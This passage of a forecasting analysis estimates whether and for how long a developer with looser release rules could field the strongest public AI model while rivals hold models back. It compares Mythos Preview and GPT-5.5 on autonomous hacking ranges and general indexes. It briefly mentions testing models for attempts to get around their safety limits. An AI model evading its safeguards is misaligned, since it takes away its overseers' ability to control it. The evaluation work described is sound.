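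In this invented example, a company worth $500 billion that expected to pay for all the damage would wait. A company worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so a 1% chance of disaster gives it an expected loss of only $200 million, and it would release the model. In practice, a court might not make either company pay, since the attacker is more directly to blame. California's penalties of up to $1 million per violation would hardly change the calculation.

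Corporate customers may be a stronger restraint. *Prepameten model umetne inteligence* notes that security experts fear attacks on banks and hospitals, which a developer would also like as customers. Such customers want a supplier that won't help their attackers and whose model won't become unavailable for 19 days, as Fable 5 did, so a developer that sells to large companies has a reason to avoid provoking the government. A developer that mainly serves hobbyists, or publishes weights to build a following, faces less of this pressure.

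#### Scarce chips and internal use

Chips used to serve customers can't be used at the same time to train the next model. A developer short of computing power may therefore prefer to sell a smaller model and keep the largest one for its own researchers. OpenAI partly did this when it sold GPT-6.1 Sol and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although it said the reason was the larger model's behaviour.

The better models become at AI research, the more a developer gains by keeping one to itself. Holding a model back for this reason protects the public from misuse but doesn't slow the race between developers.

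### Calls for a slowdown

If competition is the only thing keeping developers from being careful, they should welcome a slowdown that applies to everyone. In 2026 some of them asked for one, though they differed on what should slow down and who should enforce it.

OpenAI slowed down first, and it didn't make its pause depend on what other developers did. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is the year's best counterexample to the claim that no developer can risk pausing alone. It is a small one, though, because two weeks is short compared with OpenAI's lead over most of its rivals, and OpenAI launched Astra 16 days after the announcement.

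By the start of December, OpenAI was also proposing capability limits for all developers. If enforced, such limits would remove the penalty for pausing alone.

Anthropic wants the law to enforce a waiting period. The one in Amodei's November outline would restrict a developer's internal use of a new model, which a delay in sales would not. It would also hurt Anthropic, whose model led the main index that month, so the proposal isn't simply a way to hold back competitors. Still, Anthropic's policy as of July did not commit it to such a wait on its own, which fits its refusal to promise alone what it recommends for the industry.

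Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and that he suggested the review could later become compulsory. The body would test for hacking, biological threats and attempts by models to get around their safety limits, and would update its tests every quarter. It would cover open and closed models from any country, whereas the White House framework leaves out open models, but it would exempt models from start-ups and universities that are not at the frontier. While the scheme stayed voluntary, a Chinese developer would have little reason to join a body led by the United States, and a developer anywhere with a loose release policy could decline to take part.

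Of the large American developers, Meta has the most to lose from a slowdown. It has spent heavily to catch up, and a pause would leave it behind the leaders while it still had to pay for expensive data centres. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that each company is responsible for its own pace, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse agent as an example. Meta and xAI both signed the White House accord two weeks later, but a company can do the monitoring and audits described in the accord without agreeing to slow down.

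## Estimating the chance of such a release and the length of the lead

A forecaster can estimate the chance that a developer with looser rules releases the strongest public model by multiplying a short chain of probabilities. To estimate how long the lead would last, the forecaster has to work out which of three events would end it first.

Both estimates need a precisely worded event. In the example below, the event is that during 2027 Meta, xAI or an open-weight developer offers the public a model that scores higher than every other public model on a named general index, while a stricter developer is holding back a model at least as good.

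A vaguer wording could count releases that nobody was worried about. On 12 October 2026, for instance, Meta launched Muse Wonder Full, which scored three points higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Gemini 4 Argon, which Google was still restricting. But anyone could already buy Claude Opus 5.5, which scored higher than both, so Meta never had the strongest public model. The example leaves out OpenAI because it already sells models at or near the top, and counting it as a looser developer would largely settle the question in advance.

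### The chance of a release

Three things have to happen. A looser developer must have a comparable model while a stricter one holds back, it must choose to release that model to the public, and no government may stop it. The chance that all three happen is

$$P = P(\text{capable}) \times P(\text{releases} \mid \text{capable}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{capable, releases})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The inputs in this table are illustrative guesses. For the last column, one input moves between its low and high values while the other two stay at their middle values.

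| Input | Low | Middle | High | Result when only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a comparable model while others hold back | 15% | 40% | 70% | 6% to 28% |
| Chooses a public release | 30% | 50% | 80% | 10% to 26% |
| No government stops it | 60% | 80% | 95% | 12% to 19% |
| All three multiplied | 3% | 16% | 53% | – |

The first input changes the result most because its high value is almost five times its low value. The inputs are multiplied together, so the effect of each depends on the ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study how far behind the followers are before studying export law.

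In 2026 the followers were too far behind to overtake a model that its developer was holding back. The longest delay was 63 days, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the leading models by four months on average since January, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023 and never by less than four. For a follower to release the strongest public model, a stricter developer would have to hold its model back about twice as long as Anthropic did, or the follower would have to halve its lag. The middle estimate is as high as 40% mainly because Meta came within two points of the leader on one index in October.

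The second input depends on who the developer is. Moonshot promised to publish the weights of its best model and did so, which suggests a high value. OpenAI planned a restricted release when it had a model like Mythos, and a company with a looser release policy might become cautious too.

The third input is the chance that no government stops the release. Between April and November, the US government intervened in two of about ten flagship launches by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Neither intervention kept a model from the public for more than 19 days, so neither would have prevented a release at some point during a whole year. But those models had safeguards, and a model with few safeguards would probably alarm officials more. If that lowers the third input to 40%, the middle result falls from 16% to 8%.

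Splitting the chain into more steps can also easily produce a low estimate. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, although every step looks likely. A forecaster who adds steps has to estimate the probability of each one given that all the earlier ones have happened, and that probability is often close to 100%.

#### A check against the record

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held back six general models in 2026: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra, Argon and Carbon. None of the looser developers took first place on a general index during any of these hold-backs. (On hacking alone the count might be one, since Muse Wonder topped Vals' cybersecurity ranking in October.)

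Zero out of six is weak evidence. A standard formula for such cases, Laplace's rule of succession, starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely and then updates on the record. After *n* hold-backs without a loose release, the chance of at least one in the next *m* is

$$\frac{m}{n + m + 1}$$

This gives about 13% for the next hold-back and 46% for at least one in the next six. The 46% is almost three times the middle estimate of 16%, and it is probably too high because the rule leaves out what the lags show about how far behind the followers were. Still, someone who thinks Meta's spending has made the lags of early 2026 irrelevant has reason to choose an estimate well above 16%.

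### How long the lead would last

The lead starts on the day the looser developer releases its model. It ends at the earliest of three events:

- the stricter developer releases its own model with safeguards;
- another developer releases an equal model;
- an open-weight model catches up.

If the waiting times for these events are *S*, *E* and *W*, the length of the lead is

$$L = \min(S, E, W)$$

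When the waits are uncertain, the average lead is shorter than the shortest average wait, because any one of the three events can happen early and end it. People tend to estimate each wait separately and take the shortest, which overestimates the lead. Suppose the average waits are two, two and five months. If each event happened exactly on time, the lead would last two months. If instead each event were equally likely to happen on any day, independently of the others, their monthly rates would add up to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/5 = 1.2, and the average lead would be 1/1.2 months, or about 25 days.

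The lead would probably last between 25 days and two months, since building safeguards takes some minimum time but nobody can predict exactly how long. The developers' waits also affect each other, because a loose release would give the stricter developer a reason to hurry, and rivals could start training on the new model's answers immediately.

The stricter developer may also have started work on its safeguards long before the lead begins. Suppose another company had released a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but without such safeguards, on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so the lead could have lasted at most 47 days, rather than the full 63 days between Anthropic's announcement and that release.

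### The gaps of 2026

No developer with a looser release policy took the lead in these cases, so they are access gaps. They show how quickly the first two kinds of event can happen.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | GPT-5.5 released, 23 April | 16 |
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | Fable 5 released, 9 June | 63 |
| Mythos Preview in internal use, 24 February | GPT-5.5 released, 23 April | 58 |
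| Mythos Preview in internal use, 24 February | Fable 5 released, 9 June | 105 |
| Press reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | GPT-6.2 Astra released, 17 November | 50 |

Counting from the announcement is a very common error when measuring technical progress. The 16-day gap in the first row leaves out the 42 days between Anthropic's staff beginning to use Mythos Preview widely and the company announcing it. Adding those days gives 58, but that is also wrong, because it compares the day Anthropic had a model with the day OpenAI began selling one. OpenAI was already finishing a similar model when Anthropic made its announcement, so the two laboratories may have been only weeks apart.

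The start date depends on the question. The public's wait for a model it had heard about starts at the announcement. Measuring how far behind a rival's research was requires the dates when both models were completed, which companies seldom publish.

The 50-day gap for GPT-6.1 Astra measures how long OpenAI took to fix or replace a model, not how long it took to add blocks, because OpenAI replaced the shelved model with a newer one. The gap also left no opening at the top of the market. Throughout those weeks people could buy Claude Opus 5.5, which led the Artificial Analysis index in September and October, and a looser developer would still have had to beat it.

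Mythos Preview left room for another developer to put the strongest model in public hands, because Anthropic's other models were weaker. Axios reported in April that Anthropic conceded Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic (2026) wrote on 28 May that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. GPT-5.5 was the only earlier candidate to close the gap.

### Whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview

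The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to carry out the whole attack by itself.

In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview completed three attacks in ten attempts, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*. GPT-5.5 also completed three in ten. On those figures the models look equal, and some people said so at the time.

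AISI then received a version of Mythos Preview from later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that every other model had failed all ten attempts on Cooling Tower.

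With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos were equally good at "The Last Ones", chance alone would produce a gap in Mythos's favour at least as large as the one observed about 18% of the time. For "Cooling Tower" the figure is about 11%. Neither result is convincing by itself, but both favour Mythos.

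Broader evidence is consistent with this. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly test exploit writing, into one index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who called the two models equal were often right about the version they had seen.

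#### The danger of a single benchmark

Several early comparisons also used tests too easy to show how far apart the two models are. For example, AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks includes six that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time within a limit on how much text it could process, and the sixth every time without the limit.

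Buntz (2026), in *How OpenAI’s recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic’s gated Claude Mythos*, compared the published scores on nine benchmarks and warned that such comparisons are imprecise. Some of his pairs give opposite impressions:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggering known software flaws | 83 | 81.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 94.5 | 93.6 |
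| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work at the command line | 82 | 82.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Very hard academic questions | 56.8 | 41.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Epoch AI suspects that the CyberGym benchmark is essentially saturated, partly because its instructions don't make clear that a model must use the particular flaw it is given. Anyone who relied on it alone would have concluded that the public got Mythos-level hacking after 16 days.

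"Hacking" also covers more than one skill. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit for it. It considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits but is unsure how much better it is at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Greater ability may not explain all of the rise, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code of curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

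The 16-day figure is defensible for some uses, because GPT-5.5 probably gave the public something close to Mythos Preview for finding software flaws, though not for difficult programming or developing exploits.

#### Whether safeguards were on

AISI doesn't report whether OpenAI's safeguards were active when it tested GPT-5.5 on the ranges. If they weren't blocking requests, the results show what the model could do, but an ordinary subscriber would have got less help from it. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor its partners' use of Mythos Preview, but not to block any of it. The networks also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

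Fable 5, whose release ends the 63-day period, raises a similar problem. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without its blocks, as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, so Fable 5's underlying ability was about the same as Mythos Preview's. But Fable 5 blocks requests for exploits, so the 63 days don't measure how long the public waited for a model that would provide them.

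### Turning points into months

When nobody has matched a model yet, a forecaster can estimate the wait from the difference in scores. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier estimate was about 15. If a follower improves at the same rate, the months it needs to close a gap of Δ points are

$$\text{months} = \frac{12\,\Delta}{\text{points per year}}$$

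Five points therefore correspond to 4.0 to 4.3 months. The table applies this conversion to scores that Epoch AI published in September, and compares each model with Fable 5, which scored 162.5. Mythos Preview isn't on the list, so the table uses Fable 5 in its place.

| Model | Released | Points below Fable 5 | Months to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April | 0.8 | 0.6–0.7 |
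| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9 July | 1.4 | 1.1–1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April | 3.8 | 3.0–3.3 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July | 5.2 | 4.1–4.4 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 12 August | 6.3 | 5.1–5.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 5 August | 7.3 | 5.9–6.3 |

The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a margin of about three points either way, which corresponds to about two and a half months. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval is almost the same, so the two are tied in general ability, and even the ordinary GPT-5.5's interval overlaps with Fable 5's.

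The rate also changes between periods. Among models that don't reason at length before answering, the best score rose by only six points a year, so a five-point gap would have equaled ten months of progress.

#### Two ways to measure a lag

The formula can give a different lag from one measured by calendar dates. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026 at eight points, which the formula converts to 6.4 to 6.9 months, but Epoch AI's direct measurement of the lag is four months.

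The two measures of the lag may differ because the formula assumes that the leading score climbs smoothly, while a directly measured lag starts at a jump. In Epoch AI's scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 151.0 when it was released on 20 April, and the best model on the list had 158.6. The formula converts that 7.6-point gap to about six and a half months. But the first closed model to score above 151 was Gemini 3 Pro, only five months earlier, on 18 November 2025. It raised the leading score from below 151 straight to 153.1.

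The formula is usually more relevant to the length of a lead, because it estimates how long a follower still needs to reach the leader's present score. The directly measured lag shows how old the follower's abilities are. A figure such as "four months" is ambiguous unless its source specifies which measure it uses.

#### Checking the method on Mythos

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models, which had improved by 13.6 points a year. At that rate, the gap equals 5.1 months of progress, so if Anthropic's other models had kept to the old trend, one of them would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early September.

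The actual wait was about three and a half months, a month and a half less than the formula predicted. Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the trend in April, and Opus 4.8 was still behind Mythos Preview at the end of May. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, 108 days after the Mythos announcement. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index, compared with 161 for Fable 5.

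Part of the difference may be measurement error, since Anthropic had few tests hard enough for Mythos Preview and gave its score wide error bars. Faster progress is the other likely reason. Mowshowitz attributes the jump to Anthropic learning to use a larger model well, and Opus 5 was the first Opus to fall on the new, higher trend. A developer that finds a better method can use it in its next models, so a lead measured against the old trend will tend to look too long.

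#### Mixing versions of an index

Anthropic's 5.8 points come from its own version of the Epoch index, so they have to be divided by Anthropic's rate of 13.6 points a year. Using Epoch AI's rate of 14 would change the answer by only a few days, but the two versions can rank models differently. Opus 5 is slightly above Fable 5 on Anthropic's version and 0.9 points below it on Epoch AI's.

The same error can occur within a single index. In June, ProPakistani reported Epoch AI scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, Epoch AI had revised them to 162.5 and 161.7. Comparing Fable 5's June score with GPT-5.6 Sol's September score of 161.1 would make the two models look level. In the September scores, Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.4 points, or about five weeks.

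#### Converting from the length of tasks

AISI offers a second route from ability to time. It estimates how long a hacking task can be, measured by how long a human expert would need, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If one model can handle tasks *k* times as long as another can, it is ahead by

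$$4.7 \times \log_2 k \ \text{months}$$

A model that can handle tasks three times as long would be about seven and a half months ahead. This method measures hacking directly, which a general index doesn't. But it fails for the strongest models, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the ratio of their task lengths to other models' is a guess. The doubling time is also uncertain, since AISI had estimated it at eight months as recently as November 2025.

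### Turnover at the top

How long past leaders stayed in first place is another guide to how soon someone would overtake a looser developer. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest in that period, for just over three months.

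Seven weeks understates how long a developer with a looser release policy could lead, because many models lost first place to a newer model from the same company, which kept that company in the lead. For example, OpenAI replaced its own leading model three times between December 2025 and April 2026, moving from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro.

Counting by company gives a different picture. The release dates in Epoch AI's list produce these stays at the top:

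| Company | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
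| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |

The median stay in first place is 78 days, but the stays fall into two groups. OpenAI's last three each lasted six or seven months, while Google lost first place within about three weeks both times. A company that takes the lead with one good model while a stronger rival is about to release its next one should expect to lose it about as quickly as Google did. Meta or xAI would probably be in that position.

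Many of these changes were smaller than the error in the scores. The list also includes only models that Epoch AI could score, so it leaves out Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI had scored it, OpenAI's last stay at the top might have ended on 7 April. A permissive developer's lead ends when a rival matches it, which can happen some weeks before the rival moves clearly ahead.

### Forecasts of parity with Mythos

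In April 2026, several people predicted when others would match Mythos Preview. Most didn't define a match, so whether they were right depends partly on the measure used.

| Forecast | Period it covers | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham of Anthropic: similar models from other companies in 6 to 18 months | 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2027 | Too slow for general ability; roughly right for hacking |
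| Mowshowitz: OpenAI on the order of months | Mid to late 2026 | Right |
| Mowshowitz: Google probably a few more months | Late 2026 | Right |
| Mowshowitz: open models in one to two years | April 2027 to April 2028 | Not due |
| Interconnects: open models 6 to 18 months after a closed laboratory has the ability | 24 August 2026 to 24 August 2027, counted from internal use | Still open |

The accuracy of Graham's forecast depends on which ability is measured. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public 93 days after the Mythos announcement, and Epoch AI's scores for it and Fable 5 are within each other's margin of error. Six months was therefore too long for general ability. For hacking, the plausible public matches from looser or slower rivals came later. Meta launched Muse Wonder after 188 days and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon after 217, both just inside Graham's period. OpenAI released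 GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for hacking, after 149 days, but blocked it from writing exploits.

Mowshowitz did better because he gave each company its own date. OpenAI needed three to five months, depending on whether one counts GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, and Google needed six or seven. However, his forecast of "months" would have been right over a wide range of dates.

#### A countdown for open-weight models

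Citizen Hacker's *When does the capability Anthropic refused to release become available to everyone?* took a more testable approach. It set three thresholds from Mythos Preview's scores (94.5% on GPQA Diamond, 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro and 83.1% on CyberGym) and counted down to the day when a model without restrictions would pass all three. Requiring a model to pass all three avoids declaring a match based on one benchmark. By Buntz's figures, GPT-5.5 missed all three thresholds in April, SWE-bench Pro by 19 points and the other two by about one point each.

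Citizen Hacker defines the end of the countdown inconsistently, once as a match by an "unrestricted model" and elsewhere as a match by an open-weight one, and these could happen months apart. It also reported that open-weight models had already overtaken the best closed models on sale, based on CyberGym benchmark scores of 68.7% for GLM-5.1 and 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic later revised the Opus score to 74%, which puts Opus ahead.

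Citizen Hacker also found that the time open-weight models took to match closed ones on SWE-bench Verified, an older programming test, fell from 440 days to 106 over about two years. At 106 days, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview on 22 July 2026. Kimi K3, released six days before that date, was still about five points behind Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. SWE-bench Verified was a poor basis for such a forecast because some models had seen its problems in training.

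It is harder to check whether an open-weight model has since matched Mythos Preview at hacking alone. An obvious candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong coding model that Moonshot published in November, seven months after the Mythos announcement. The cleanest test would be to run it on "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" with the same limit AISI set for Mythos Preview, 100 million tokens per attempt. More than ten attempts would help, since a score of three out of ten has already misled people once.
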